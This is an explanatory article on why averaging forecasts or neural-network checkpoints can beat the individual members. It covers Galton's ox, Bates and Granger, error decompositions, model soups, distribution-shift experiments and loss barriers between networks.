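# Why averaging model checkpoints can outperform each source: lessons from forecast combination

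## What is averaged: forecasts, predictions and model parameters

A forecast combination merges several forecasts of the same quantity into one, usually by averaging them. It is common in retail, energy, economics and epidemiology, and *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) finds it in almost 14% of the forecasting papers of 2021. Parameter averaging, a newer practice from machine learning, combines several trained versions of one neural network into a single network by averaging the numbers inside them. The resulting network is sometimes better than every original. Both practices raise the question of why a plain average can outperform the forecasts or models being averaged. The two literatures have developed largely separately, and no detailed comparison of them seems to exist. The question also matters for safety because developers merge models trained to refuse harmful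 requests, and a gain in accuracy does not guarantee that the merged model still refuses them.

The forecasts or models in an average are its members, and each member's share of the average is its coefficient. Forecasters call these shares "weights". Machine-learning researchers use that word for a network's parameters, so "optimal weights" means different things in the two fields.

### From an ox to airline passengers

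The usual starting point is a competition at a livestock show in the west of England, where 787 people paid sixpence each to guess what an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. In *Vox Populi*, Galton (1907) reported that the median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight 1,198. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked the archived worksheets and found that the median was 1,208 and the ox weighed 1,197. The mean guess, which Galton published only after a reader wrote in about it, matched the corrected weight exactly.

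Galton himself preferred the median, citing the democratic principle of "one vote one value". Everyone's guess counted equally because, as Wallis points out, a one-off contest leaves no record of past errors from which to calculate better weights.

Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, did have such a record. They took two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and used the past errors of each to decide how much it should count. The combined forecasts could have a lower mean squared error than either original set. The economist Graham Elliott likens the idea to choosing a portfolio: an investor mixes shares according to how much each one varies and how far they move together, and Bates and Granger mixed forecasts in the same way. In general, with forecasts y₁ to y_N,

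combined forecast = c₁y₁ + c₂y₂ + … + c_N y_N,

where the coefficients c₁ to c_N normally sum to one. Equal coefficients give every member 1/N, as with the ox. Fitted coefficients come from optimising performance on past or held-out data.

### Averaging outputs and averaging parameters

A neural network is a function f(x, θ) that turns an input x, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a probability for each possible label. Its parameters θ are the millions or billions of numbers that determine which output each input produces. Training adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters.

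Most developers now start from a pretrained model (with parameters θ₀), already trained on a large and varied body of data, rather than from random numbers. They then fine-tune it by continuing to train it on a narrower task. Different settings, such as the size of the training steps or the random order of the examples, lead from θ₀ to different final parameters θ₁, θ₂ and so on. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) describes the conventional recipe as keeping the version with the highest accuracy on held-out data and discarding the others.

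There are two ways to combine several trained models. Prediction averaging, which machine-learning researchers call ensembling, runs every model on the input and averages the outputs. Parameter averaging averages the models' parameters and runs the single network that results.

| What the developer averages | Formula with equal coefficients | Networks to run for each input |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | [f(x, θ₁) + … + f(x, θ_N)] / N | N |
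| Parameters | f(x, (θ₁ + … + θ_N) / N) | 1 |

Prediction averaging is forecast combination with networks as the forecasters. Parameter averaging has no exact counterpart in forecast combination, because it averages the parameters that produce the predictions instead of the predictions.

Averaging parameters is also more restrictive, because the parameters must correspond one to one and the networks therefore need the same architecture. *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging* (Matena and Raffel, 2021) also assumes that the networks started training from the same initial values. The paper then interprets the plain average statistically. Suppose the plausible values for each member's parameters follow a bell curve centred on that member's trained values, with the same width in every direction and for every member. The arithmetic mean is then the set of parameters that is most plausible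 under all the curves jointly. Using equal coefficients therefore amounts to assuming that every parameter of every member is known with the same certainty.

*Model Merging*, a conference tutorial by Raffel, Ehghaghi and Ciccone, traces parameter averaging back to Ruppert, who in 1988 averaged the successive values from a single optimisation run. Utans averaged across several networks in "Weight Averaging for Neural Networks and Local Resampling Schemes", which is listed in the schedule of IMLM-96, a 1996 workshop on combining learned models. Utans trained the networks on resampled versions of one data set and averaged their parameters, which left a single network to store and run. On the examples tried, the averaged network performed about as well as averaging the outputs.

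The idea became popular much later, with the model soups of Wortsman and colleagues. A model soup is the parameter average of models fine-tuned separately from one pretrained model. A uniform soup gives them all equal weight. A greedy soup starts with the model with the highest held-out accuracy, tries adding the others in descending order of accuracy, and keeps each one only if the soup's held-out accuracy does not fall.

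Another way to write such averages uses task vectors. A task vector is what fine-tuning has added to a model: τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀, the fine-tuned parameters minus those of the base. A developer can add several task vectors to the base, scaled by some factor λ:

merged parameters = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + … + τ_N).

Raffel and colleagues describe adding task vectors to a base model as equivalent to averaging "in a sense". If N task vectors are each scaled by λ = 1/N, the base cancels out and the result is exactly the uniform soup. With any other λ, the base is also a member, with coefficient 1 − Nλ. Adding two task vectors with λ = 1 gives θ₁ + θ₂ − θ₀. The coefficients still sum to one, but the base has a coefficient of minus one, so the merged model need not lie between its members.

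### Better than which member?

"The average beats its members" can mean at least three things, and published summaries do not always make clear which. The weakest claim is that the average beats the typical member, meaning that its loss is lower than the mean of the members' losses. A stronger claim is that it beats the pick, the member a sensible person would have chosen in advance from past errors or held-out accuracy. The strongest claim is that it beats the best member in hindsight, the one with the lowest loss once the outcomes are known.

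The mean guess at the livestock show was far better than the typical guess. It only tied the best guess, because one competitor guessed exactly 1,197 pounds and won the prize. With 787 entries, somebody was likely to be very close, but nobody could have known beforehand who it would be. Someone choosing in advance would presumably have asked one of the butchers, and comparing the mean with a butcher's guess is a different test from comparing it with the typical or best guess.

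In forecasting, Wang and colleagues write that combinations give substantially better forecasts "on average relative to constituent models", which is closest to a claim about the typical member. Bates and Granger made the strong claim of a lower error than either set of forecasts. The theory behind it is that if forecasters knew the variances and covariances of the forecast errors, the best coefficients would give a combination of unbiased forecasts an error variance no higher than that of the best member. In practice, they have to estimate those quantities.

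*Model soups* compares parameter averages with the typical member, the member picked on held-out data, and the best member. For pairs of models, Wortsman and colleagues make the first comparison by subtracting the mean accuracy of the two members from the accuracy of their average. A greedy soup is constructed to be at least as accurate on the held-out data as the member picked there, but this guarantee does not extend to new data. The paper's headline comparisons are with the best individual model, and the results depend on the type of soup. Among 72 fine-tuned versions of the image model CLIP, the greedy soup scored above the best member on the ImageNet test, while the uniform soup scored slightly below it.

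For a developer deciding what to release, the relevant comparison is usually between the average and the member they would otherwise pick. They wouldn't deliberately release a typical member, and only by luck would they pick the one that turns out to be best.

### The guarantee for squared error

One of these comparisons comes with a mathematical guarantee. Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived it for networks whose outputs are numbers, but it holds for any forecasts. Let t be the truth, yᵢ the members' forecasts and ȳ their average, and let the loss be the squared error. Then

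mean of (yᵢ − t)² − (ȳ − t)² = mean of (yᵢ − ȳ)².

Under squared error, the members' mean loss minus the loss of their average equals the spread of the members around that average. This follows from writing each member's error as yᵢ − t = (yᵢ − ȳ) + (ȳ − t), where yᵢ is the member's prediction, ȳ is the average prediction and t is the target, then squaring it and taking the mean over members. The squared terms give the spread and the loss of the average, and the cross term vanishes because deviations from a mean sum to zero. Since the spread cannot be negative, the loss of the average never exceeds the members' mean loss, and it is strictly lower unless all the members are identical.

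Two examples show how much this is worth. In both of them the truth is 10.

| | Forecasts 7 and 12 | Forecasts 12 and 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Members' losses | 9 and 4 | 4 and 36 |
| Members' mean loss | 6.5 | 20 |
| Average forecast | 9.5 | 14 |
| Loss of the average | 0.25 | 16 |
| Spread | 6.25 | 4 |

With forecasts of 7 and 12, averaging removes nearly all of the loss, and the combined forecast easily beats both members. With 12 and 16, the guarantee still holds, since the combined forecast's loss of 16 is less than the members' average loss of 20. But the better forecast alone has a loss of 4, so anyone with reason to trust that forecaster would have done better to ignore the other one.

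The forecasts 7 and 12 are on opposite sides of the truth, 10, so their errors partly cancel. The forecasts 12 and 16 are both too high, so their average is further from the truth than 12 is. On a single occasion, an equal average of two forecasts can beat the better one only if the two fall on opposite sides of the truth and the larger error is less than three times the smaller. For example, 9 and 15 are on opposite sides of 10, but their average, 12, is further away than 9. Wang and colleagues note that forecasters would like the forecasts they combine to straddle the truth, but that this rarely happens because most forecasts draw on overlapping information and similar methods.

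The condition is less strict over a series of occasions. Suppose two forecasters are too high by 2 and 6 one month and by 6 and 2 the next. They never straddle the truth, and each has a mean loss of 20. Their average is too high by 4 both times, so its loss is 16, which beats both of them. When two forecasters never straddle the truth, their average can beat both only if each is the worse one on some occasions. Even then, the average can lose to the better forecaster if the other's errors are large enough in its bad months.

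The same arithmetic applies to the guesses of the ox's weight. The mean guess had no error, so the average squared error of the individual guesses came entirely from their spread. Wallis cites a standard deviation of about 62 pounds for the guesses, which is therefore also their root-mean-square error.

The right-hand side of the equation doesn't include the true value, so one can measure the spread on inputs for which nobody yet knows the right answer, a point Krogh and Vedelsby emphasized. Someone holding forecasts of 12 and 16 knows before the event that the loss of their average will be exactly 4 lower than the members' mean loss, but not whether the remaining loss will be 0 or 400. If they have no idea which forecaster is better and would otherwise toss a coin, their expected loss from picking one is the members' mean loss, so averaging also lowers their expected loss by 4 compared with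 picking. The guarantee becomes less useful as they learn more about the forecasters.

The coefficients need not be equal for this to work. Krogh and Vedelsby let them differ, provided that they are positive and sum to one, and use the same coefficients in each of the three means. With a negative coefficient, the "spread" can be negative, so the guarantee no longer holds.

### Why the guarantee does not reach the parameters

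The guarantee holds for any loss that is convex in the quantity being averaged, which means that the loss at an average of several values is never higher than the average of the losses at those values. Squared error is convex in the forecast, and the usual training loss for classifiers is convex in both the predicted probabilities and the raw scores behind them. For losses other than squared error, the size of the gain has a different formula, but the loss of the averaged prediction still cannot exceed the average loss of its members.

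Even when predictions are averaged, the result can be less accurate than the models are on average. Suppose two models answer a yes-or-no question, and one gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 while the other gives it 0.1. The first model is right and the second is wrong, so their mean accuracy is 50%. Their averaged prediction gives the right answer a probability of only 0.35, so it is wrong and its accuracy is 0%. Much of the evidence on merged models consists of accuracy figures, so a merged model can score below its typical member in these results without contradicting any theorem.

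The guarantee does not generally hold for averaged parameters. Networks multiply parameters together across layers and pass the results through nonlinear functions, so the loss is generally not convex in the parameters. If a network's output were a linear function of its parameters, averaging parameters would give the same result as averaging predictions, and the guarantee would still hold.

A small network with two internal units shows how averaging parameters can fail. Each unit multiplies the input x by a parameter and replaces any negative result with zero, and the network adds the two units' outputs. In network A the parameters are 1 and −1, so one unit passes on positive inputs, the other turns negative inputs positive, and the network computes the absolute value of x. Network B has the same parameters in the other order, −1 and 1, and computes the same function. Averaging the two networks'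 predictions therefore still gives the absolute value of x, but averaging their parameters gives 0 and 0, and a network with those parameters outputs zero for every input.

This ambiguity is enormous in large networks, where the n units of each layer can be arranged in n! equivalent orders (Song and Zheng, 2026, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*). Networks trained separately from random starting points settle on unrelated orderings, and averaging them typically ruins performance even when they are equally accurate. Fine-tuning from a shared pretrained model largely avoids the problem, because each unit keeps roughly the role it acquired in pretraining.

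What remains for parameter averages is a limit on the damage. For two members, Song and Zheng give the bound

loss of the average − members' mean loss ≤ (L/8) · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²,

where L measures how sharply the slope of the loss can change and ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the two sets of parameters. This is close to a mirror image of the result for forecasts, although neither paper makes the comparison. Among predictions, distance between the members is the exact size of the gain. Among parameters, it sets how much worse than the typical member the average might be. Models with a common starting point tend to lie close together, which makes the bound tighter, but it still permits an average that is worse than both of its members.

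## The case that averaging cancels errors

When forecasts are scored by squared error, an average forecast is guaranteed only to beat its typical member. Averages often do better than that, and the usual explanation is that their members make different mistakes.

Suppose each member's error has two parts, one that all the members share and one of its own. Averaging leaves the shared part unchanged. The individual parts push some members too high and others too low, so they partly cancel, and they cancel more completely as the number of members grows. In its strongest form, the view is that this cancellation fully explains why averaging works. The members don't have to be exceptionally good, and nobody has to know which is best, as long as much of their error is their own. This view can be tested. If it is right, averaging should help most when members disagree, each extra member should help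 less than the one before, and averaging should not reduce an error that every member makes.

### Two forecasts

Take two unbiased forecasts, meaning that their errors average out to zero over many occasions. Call the errors e₁ and e₂, their standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and the correlation between them ρ. The error of an equal average is (e₁ + e₂)/2, and its variance is

(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂) / 4.

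Let the first forecast be the better one and let k be the ratio of the worse standard deviation to the better, so that σ₂ = kσ₁. The variance becomes σ₁²(1 + k² + 2ρk)/4. The average beats the better forecast when this is less than σ₁², which simplifies to

k² + 2ρk < 3, or equivalently k < √(ρ² + 3) − ρ.

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | The average beats the better forecast if k is below | Error variance of the average when both are equally good |
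|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.73 | 0.50σ² |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 0.75σ² |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 0.95σ² |
| 1 | never | σ² |

When two forecasters' errors are uncorrelated, averaging their forecasts can improve on the better forecaster even if the other's errors have a standard deviation 70% larger. At a correlation of 0.9, a standard deviation 6% larger is enough to make the average worse than the better forecaster alone. For example, if the errors have standard deviations of 10 and 12, the average's error has a standard deviation of 7.8 when ρ is 0, 9.5 when it is 0.5 and 10.7 when it is 0.9. The limit of 3 in the first row is the same as the limit for a single occasion with forecasts on opposite sides of the truth, because a correlation of −1 puts them on opposite sides every time.

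### Many forecasts and the floor

Now take N unbiased forecasts with the same error variance σ² and the same correlation ρ between every pair. The variance of their average contains N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, all divided by N²:

variance of the average = σ²/N + ((N − 1)/N)ρσ² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

When ρ is positive, ρσ² is the variance of the shared error and (1 − ρ)σ² is the variance of each member's own error. Averaging divides only the variance of the members' own errors by N, so the variance of the average cannot fall below ρσ², however many members there are.

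| Correlation | 2 members | 10 members | 100 members | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50σ² | 0.10σ² | 0.01σ² | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75σ² | 0.55σ² | 0.505σ² | 0.50σ² |
| 0.9 | 0.95σ² | 0.91σ² | 0.901σ² | 0.90σ² |

Averaging two forecasts achieves half of the possible reduction in error variance, and averaging ten achieves 90% of it, whatever the correlation between their errors. So a forecaster with ten similar methods gains little from adding ten more of the same kind, and would do better to look for one that errs differently. When the correlation is 0.9, averaging lowers the standard deviation of the error by at most about 5%, however many forecasts are included.

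Real forecasts differ in accuracy and in how strongly their errors are correlated. Käso (2020), in *About the theory of simple average forecast combinations*, allows for both differences and shows that, for unbiased forecasts, the error variance of an equal-weight average is 1/N times the members' mean error variance plus (N − 1)/N times their mean error covariance. With ten members, the mean covariance therefore has 90% of the weight. An earlier theory by Chan and Pauwels explained the success of averaging by assuming uncorrelated errors, so that the average's error approaches zero as forecasts are added. Käso objects that forecast errors usually have a high positive correlation, so averaging cannot work this way in practice.

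According to Käso's paper, an average can beat its best member because competing forecasts tend to be about equally accurate. Let N be the number of forecasts and r the smallest error variance among them divided by the largest. If the mean correlation between their errors is no higher than (Nr − 1)/(N − 1), the average should beat even the best member. With ten forecasts and r = 0.8, the limit is 0.78. The rule is deliberately strict, and a looser version replaces the largest variance with the midpoint between the smallest and the largest.

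Käso checked both rules on the 100,000 time series of the M4 forecasting competition, averaging the best 5, 10 or 15 of the 25 available forecasts for each series. Where the correlation met the strict rule, the average beat the best member at least 97% of the time. Where it met only the looser rule, the average won 71.5% of the time, and where it met neither, the win rate was mostly a few percent. Because the correlations, variances and winners all came from the same errors, this checks the algebra more than it tests whether anyone could have predicted the winners beforehand. The results omit the size of each group, so they don't show how often averaging beat the best member overall.

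### Accuracy and diversity in forecasting

A forecaster choosing members for a combination therefore has to consider both how accurate a new member is and how much its errors differ from those of the existing members. Wang and colleagues credit Mannes and colleagues (2014) and Lichtendahl and Winkler with emphasising both. Inaccurate members can make a combination worse, even if their errors differ greatly from the other members' errors.

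Lichtendahl and Winkler (2020), in *Why do some combinations perform better than others?*, started with the nine methods behind the best combination in the M4 competition. They discarded those with low accuracy or highly correlated errors, then averaged the rest after dropping the most extreme forecasts (a trimmed mean). The result was almost as accurate as the original combination and easier to produce. The small loss of accuracy is what one would expect if the discarded methods mostly repeated errors already in the combination.

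They also measured the risk of a bad forecast. Their trimmed mean had a lower risk than either the original combination or the simple mean of all nine methods, but so did a trimmed mean of all nine. Trimming alone may therefore explain the lower risk, regardless of the choice of members.

Krogh and Vedelsby pointed out that disagreement between forecasts, unlike their accuracy, can be measured before the outcomes are known. *Forecast with Forecasts (2020)* measures how much a pool of forecasts disagree and uses a group of other time series to learn how to turn that disagreement into coefficients. Disagreement is only a proxy for what matters, though, since two forecasts can be far apart because their errors are independent or because one of them is bad.

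### From predictions to parameters

This algebra does not apply directly to parameter averaging. But Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022) show in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that averaging the members' parameters gives nearly the same predictions as averaging their predictions, if the parameters are close together.

To see why, start from the averaged parameters, θ̄, and consider small changes to them. The network's prediction changes roughly in proportion to a small change in its parameters. The members differ from θ̄ in various directions, but their differences sum to zero, so these proportional effects cancel when one averages the members' predictions. Only the effects of curvature remain, and they are of the order of the distance squared:

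f(x, θ̄) = mean of f(x, θᵢ) + O(Δ²),

where Δ is the largest distance between any member's parameters and the average. Halving the distances should cut the discrepancy to about a quarter, once they are small enough.

A prediction average has a known error decomposition, which Ueda and Nakano derived in 1996. By combining it with this approximation, Ramé and colleagues obtain, for squared error,

expected error = bias² + variance/N + ((N − 1)/N) × covariance + closeness term.

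The terms before the closeness term have the same form as the forecasting formula, except for the bias, which Käso assumes to be zero. The closeness term has no counterpart in forecasting, because a forecaster averages the predictions themselves. Neither paper mentions the other field.

The terms refer to what would happen if a developer trained the network again and again, with a new random order of examples, new settings or a new sample of data. For a given input:

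- The bias is the difference between the right answer and the mean prediction over all those training runs. Averaging more runs does not change it.
- The variance is how much the prediction varies from one run to another. Averaging divides it by N.
- The covariance is how far two members of the same average depart from the mean prediction together. If it equals the variance, the members are effectively copies of one another and averaging achieves nothing.
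- The closeness term is of the order of the squared distance between the members' parameters and their average. It covers everything that the approximation leaves out.

Averaging cannot remove an error that all the forecasts or models share, but forecasters and machine learning researchers can classify such an error differently. If no forecaster foresees a recession, they all miss in the same direction that year. These misses may average out to zero over many years, so forecasters count them as covariance between their errors. If every training run misreads the same photograph, machine learning researchers count the mistake as bias, because they are comparing runs on one photograph.

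The decomposition also assumes that all members come from the same training procedure and so have the same bias. Forecasters often combine quite different methods, and Wang and colleagues cite work by Palm and Zellner suggesting that the biases of individual forecasts often offset one another. Biases might also offset one another when developers merge models fine-tuned for different purposes, but the decomposition would not capture this.

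### When there should be most to gain

Ramé and colleagues study distribution shift, where the data a model is used on differ from its training data. They distinguish two types. In a diversity shift, the inputs look different, as when a model trained on photographs has to recognise drawings. In a correlation shift, the inputs may look familiar, but their relationship to the labels has changed.

One argument links diversity shift to variance. Training restricts what a network does on inputs like those it has seen but leaves it freer elsewhere, so separate runs disagree more on unfamiliar inputs. The proof relies on strong simplifications, including a very wide network and training examples that hardly resemble one another, though the intuition doesn't depend on them. If the intuition is right, averaging should be particularly useful on unfamiliar inputs, because that is where the models have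 the most unshared error to cancel.

The main experiments used DomainBed, a benchmark for image classifiers. It has five image collections, each divided into domains such as photographs, clip art and sketches. The researchers tested on each domain in turn after training on the others. All their runs started from the same pretrained network and used moderately different settings. The single model in the table had the best validation accuracy of 20 runs, so it is the one a developer would have picked. The two columns differ in whether the network's final layer, the classifier, started with random values or was first trained while the rest of the network stayed fixed.

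| Average accuracy on DomainBed (%) | Random classifier | Classifier trained first |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 64.6 | 65.6 |
| Parameter average along one run | 66.6 | 67.1 |
| Prediction average of 20 runs | 67.1 | 67.2 |
| Parameter average of 20 runs | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Parameter average of 60 runs | 67.1 | 68.0 |

Averaging the parameters of 20 runs gained about two points over the selected run, and did roughly as well as averaging their predictions with a twentieth of the compute per input. Going from 20 to 60 runs added less than half a point, consistent with the diminishing returns in the formula. Even that comparison favors the 60 runs, because they came from three different splits of the training data and were therefore more diverse.

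The row for a single run fits the error-cancelling view less well. Checkpoints from one run share their settings, their data and most of their history, so their errors should be highly correlated. Yet averaging them produced 1.5 of the 2 points of improvement when the classifier had prior training, and 2 of the 2.2 when it started from random values. Either the errors within one run were less correlated than expected, or averaging along a run also helps in some other way.

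### One run against sixty

In a closer comparison, Ramé and colleagues trained models on clip art, product pictures and photographs from OfficeHome, a collection of pictures of everyday objects, and tested them on art. They took 60 checkpoints from one good run and 60 models from separate runs, and ranked each set by validation accuracy. They then averaged the top models in each set, increasing the number from one to 60. The two sets started out equally accurate and both improved as models were added, but the average from separate runs improved more.

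On the same test, a single model scored 62.9%, an average along one run 65.0%, an average of 20 separate runs 67.3% and an average of 60 runs 67.7%. Separate runs accounted for about half of the gain here, a larger share than on DomainBed as a whole.

The researchers also measured diversity directly, dividing the number of different errors by the number of simultaneous errors for each pair of models. Models from separate runs had a higher ratio than checkpoints from one run, and groups with a higher ratio gained more from averaging, relative to their members' mean accuracy. The relationship became steeper as the number of members rose from two to nine, which the formula also implies, because the factor (N − 1)/N on the covariance rises with N. This is good evidence that diversity increases the gain over the typical member, but weaker evidence about the gain over the best one, since a group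 can be diverse because some of its members are poor.

In the DomainBed results for TerraIncognita, a collection of wildlife photographs, the uniform average of 20 runs with a random classifier scored 48.9%, hardly better than the single model's 48.3%. Ramé and colleagues attribute the small gain to a few bad runs. An average built much like a greedy soup scored 50.5%. Choosing members for accuracy helped here, as it does in forecasting.

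### Diversity against closeness

A forecaster can look anywhere for diverse members, but someone averaging parameters wants members whose predictions differ while their parameters stay close together. Most ways of making models more different affect both. Ramé and colleagues show what happens when the members move too far apart. The figures are accuracies on the OfficeHome art test, with 20 members.

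| How the members differ | Parameter average (%) | Prediction average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same starting classifier, similar settings | 67.3 | 66.1 |
| Different starting classifiers, similar settings | 65.0 | 67.5 |
| Same starting classifier, very different settings | 56.6 | 64.3 |

The second row separates the two effects. Giving each run a different starting classifier made the models more diverse. The prediction average improved by 1.4 points, as it should if errors cancel, but the parameter average got 2.3 points worse. Only the final layer started differently in each run, and the rest started from the same pretrained network.

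In the third row, the researchers drew settings from much wider ranges. The learning rate, which controls the size of the training steps, had previously ranged from 0.00001 to 0.00005 and now went up to about 0.00032. Some of these settings produced poor models, so even the prediction average declined. But the parameter average fell to 56.6%, well below the 62.9% of a single model trained with the usual settings. Averaging 60 models instead of 20 raised it only to 59.5%. Adding models can reduce variance, but it doesn't bring distant parameters closer together.

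Some sources of diversity are less likely than others to make models unsuitable for averaging. Training on different subsets of the data and training with different objectives both made models more diverse while leaving them suitable for averaging. A parameter average of 60 models trained with three objectives scored 69.1% on the art test, compared with 67.7% with one objective.

In *The Mean is the Mirage*, Ambekar, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2026) examine a case where the developer does not control how the models differ. Hospitals fine-tune the same pretrained image model on their own private data, and another hospital wants to use the resulting models. To study this, the researchers measured the angles between the parameters of corresponding layers in models trained on photographs, cartoons and sketches. The early layers were fairly well aligned, the later layers less so, and the classifiers,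 which each model had learned from scratch, were the least aligned.

They also point out that if two sets of parameters have equal length and are at an angle φ to each other, their average is cos(φ/2) times as long as each. It loses 29% of its length at 90 degrees and half at 120 degrees. A shortened final layer gives weaker scores for every label. This is a plausible reason why different starting classifiers did so much damage in the earlier experiment, although Ambekar and colleagues calculate the loss of strength from the angles and do not isolate its effect on accuracy.

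The first row of the table poses a different problem for the theory. The parameter average beat the prediction average by a small but consistent margin, and Ramé and colleagues found the same on a second collection of images. If a parameter average worked only by imitating a prediction average, it should do about as well, not better. The difference comes entirely from the closeness term, and the theory gives that term's order of magnitude but not its sign. The researchers leave a full analysis to future work. They more confidently reject a rival explanation based on how flat the loss is around the averaged parameters.

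### A mistake that every member makes

Averaging should leave most of the error in place when that error is mostly bias. Suppose every member has a bias of 3 and an independent error with a variance of 4. A single member has an expected squared error of 9 + 4 = 13, and an average of 100 members has 9 + 0.04 = 9.04. The remaining error is almost all bias, so another thousand members would make no noticeable difference.

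Ramé and colleagues tested this with ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour is a clue to the label. A network trained on it learns to rely on colour, but in one test domain colour points to the wrong label about 90% of the time. In that domain, the single model was right 10.3% of the time, the prediction average of 20 runs 9.9% and the parameter average 10.6%. Every run had learned the same misleading rule, so averaging could not cancel the errors it caused. Over all three test domains, the parameter average did slightly worse than the single model, at 50.8% against 51.7%.

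Other training methods try to find relationships that hold in every domain. Two of these reached almost 59% on the reversed domain, but only when the researchers used data from the test domain to choose between models. When the researchers used training data instead, these methods also scored about 10%. Avoiding the shared mistake required information about the new conditions, which adding similarly trained models would not have provided.

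The members agreed on the reversed digits, so someone who measured their disagreement could easily have concluded that the prediction was reliable. But low disagreement means that averaging has little left to remove, whether or not the members are right.

### Tests on language models

Most of these experiments used image classifiers with tens of millions of parameters. Recent work on language models provides some support for the same account but also complicates it.

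*Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models (2025)* attributes the gains from averaging pretraining checkpoints to the checkpoints having explored different regions of parameter space. The gains shrink once the learning rate is very low and the checkpoints have settled close together. We would expect this from the decomposition, because the covariance of nearly identical members is nearly equal to their variance. But the evidence is about where the checkpoints lie in parameter space, and checkpoints that are some distance apart can still make the same mistakes.

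In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) study small language models that judge whether a response meets some criterion, such as being free of invented facts. Earlier work had found that merging a model trained to judge single responses with one trained to compare two responses gave a better judge. Zangooei and colleagues argue that merging helps because the two models learned from separate data and so have weakly correlated errors, and that the benefit disappears as the correlation approaches 1.

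They then created the comparison data from the first model's training examples. Across six criteria, the merged judge had a mean score of 86.6 out of 100, even with the best tested coefficient for each criterion. The single-response judge scored 87.9 without merging. Merging helped on two criteria and hurt on four.

This would be expected if training on the same examples had made the errors similar, but it doesn't show that correlation was the cause. The comparison model scored only 75.9 when judging single responses. In the two-forecast formula, a much worse forecast can make the average worse than the better forecast alone, even when their errors are uncorrelated. Isolating the effect of correlation would require two judges of similar quality, trained on the same examples in one condition and on separate examples in the other.

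Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, applied the decomposition of Ramé and colleagues to language models. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen 3.5 separately on mathematics, code, following instructions, multilingual text and safety, then merged the five resulting models. They varied the length of training from a quarter to five times the best length for each model. They were inspired by the random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The trees fit their training data too closely, but in different ways, so their errors largely cancel. Overtrained language models might merge better for the same reason.

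The opposite was true for equal parameter averages, which did best when their members had trained for less than the optimal time. By five times the optimal length, they had lost 14 to 23 percentage points of accuracy. Longer training reduced bias and raised variance, as greater depth does in trees, but it also raised the covariance between members. Averaging five members divides the variance by five but removes only a fifth of the covariance, so greater variation between members doesn't help if their errors increasingly coincide.

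Overtraining did help with TIES, a merging method that discards small parameter changes and resolves conflicts over whether a parameter should go up or down. Its best results came from training past the usual stopping point and were 2.5 to 8.7 points higher than its results at that point. Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that TIES filters out the noise that an equal average keeps.

The decomposition fits these models less well than it fits repeated runs on one task. A model fine-tuned on code and one fine-tuned on safety are trained for different tasks, so there is no reason for them to have the same bias on a mathematics problem. Longer training also tends to move the members further from their common starting point, which could increase the closeness term along with the covariance. Kozodoi and colleagues think the members stayed close enough that this was not the main problem, because the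 loss rose only moderately along the line between them. Averaging the same five models' predictions would be a more direct check, since a prediction average has no closeness term. If that average deteriorated just as much with overtraining, correlated errors would be the more likely cause.

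## The case that averaging finds a better point in parameter space

Error cancellation does not readily explain why averaging along a single run achieved most of the gain on DomainBed, or why a parameter average sometimes beat the prediction average. A second explanation is that the average of several checkpoints is a better point in the loss landscape than the checkpoints themselves. In this landscape, each possible setting of a network's parameters is a location, the loss at that setting is the height of the ground there, and training moves the network downhill.

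That can only work if the ground between them is low.

### Barriers between good networks

The absolute-value network showed that a network can fail to average with a reordered copy of itself. A variant of it shows how the failure builds up between the two copies. Write relu(z) for the operation that keeps a positive z and replaces a negative one with zero, and take the network

relu(x) − relu(−x),

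which always outputs x. Its two units multiply the input by 1 and −1, and the network then multiplies their results by 1 and −1 before adding them. Swapping the units reverses the sign of all four parameters but leaves the output at x. A fraction α of the way from the original to the swapped copy, each parameter is 1 − 2α times its original value, so the output is (1 − 2α)²x. A quarter of the way along, the output has already fallen to x/4. At the midpoint, which is the parameter average, it is zero for every input. Anyone who noticed the swap could put the copy's units back in order before averaging, and the average would then be the original network.

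Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, looked for such failures in practical networks. They define the error barrier between two networks as the highest error on the straight line between them, minus the mean of the two networks' errors. Two networks with a barrier of about zero are linearly mode connected, a term that *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) traces to the 2019 paper. In their experiments, Frankle and colleagues treated a barrier below two percentage points as no barrier.

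In an experiment on several image classifiers, two copies of each network started from the same random values and were trained in the same way, except that each copy saw the examples in a different random order and with different random alterations. Averaging the copies barely raised the error only for the smallest network, which reads handwritten digits. For all the larger ones, the error at points between the two copies in parameter space rose to the level of random guessing. A common starting point is therefore not enough to make averaging work.

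They then trained each network for a while before copying it, so that the copies shared the early part of their training.

| Network | Training data | Shared training needed before the barrier disappears |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | None |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 (small images) | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which might have explained the result. To check, Frankle and colleagues trained the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for a full-length run after the split. The barriers were practically the same as before, so the result came from the shared early training rather than the shorter separation.

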